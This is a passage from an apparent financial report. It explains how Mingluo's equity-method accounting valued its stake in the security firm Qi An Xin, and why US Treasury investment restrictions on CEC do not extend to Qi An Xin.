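The investment looks better than this in Mingluo's own accounts, which show net assets of 4.58 billion yuan at the end of 2023, 23 percent more than Mingluo had paid for the shares. But Mingluo used the equity method, under which an investor starts with what it paid and adds or subtracts its share of changes in the other company's net assets. The market price does not affect the result unless the investor recognises a fall in value. Mingluo's share of Qi An Xin's profits and losses had reduced the total. The increase came from a capital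 reserve of 1.08 billion yuan, probably in large part because Qi An Xin had sold new shares to other investors at higher prices. The book value was about 37.5 yuan a share, far more than Zhongdian Jintou paid seven months later.

### US restrictions on CEC

CEC is subject to US investment restrictions, but they do not extend to Qi An Xin through CEC's shareholding. The restrictions prohibit Americans from trading in a listed company's publicly traded securities. The US Treasury listed CEC on 3 June 2021 under a programme aimed at companies that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industries. The restrictions took effect on 2 August 2021, and the period for selling existing holdings ended on 3 June 2022, according to the Treasury's sanctions database, OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*.

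The entry for CEC mentions Nanjing Panda, another publicly traded company in which it holds shares, but not Qi An Xin. Under this programme, listing a company does not automatically cover the companies it owns. Even the Treasury's stricter rule for other sanctions applies only at 50 percent ownership, more than twice CEC's stake in Qi An Xin.
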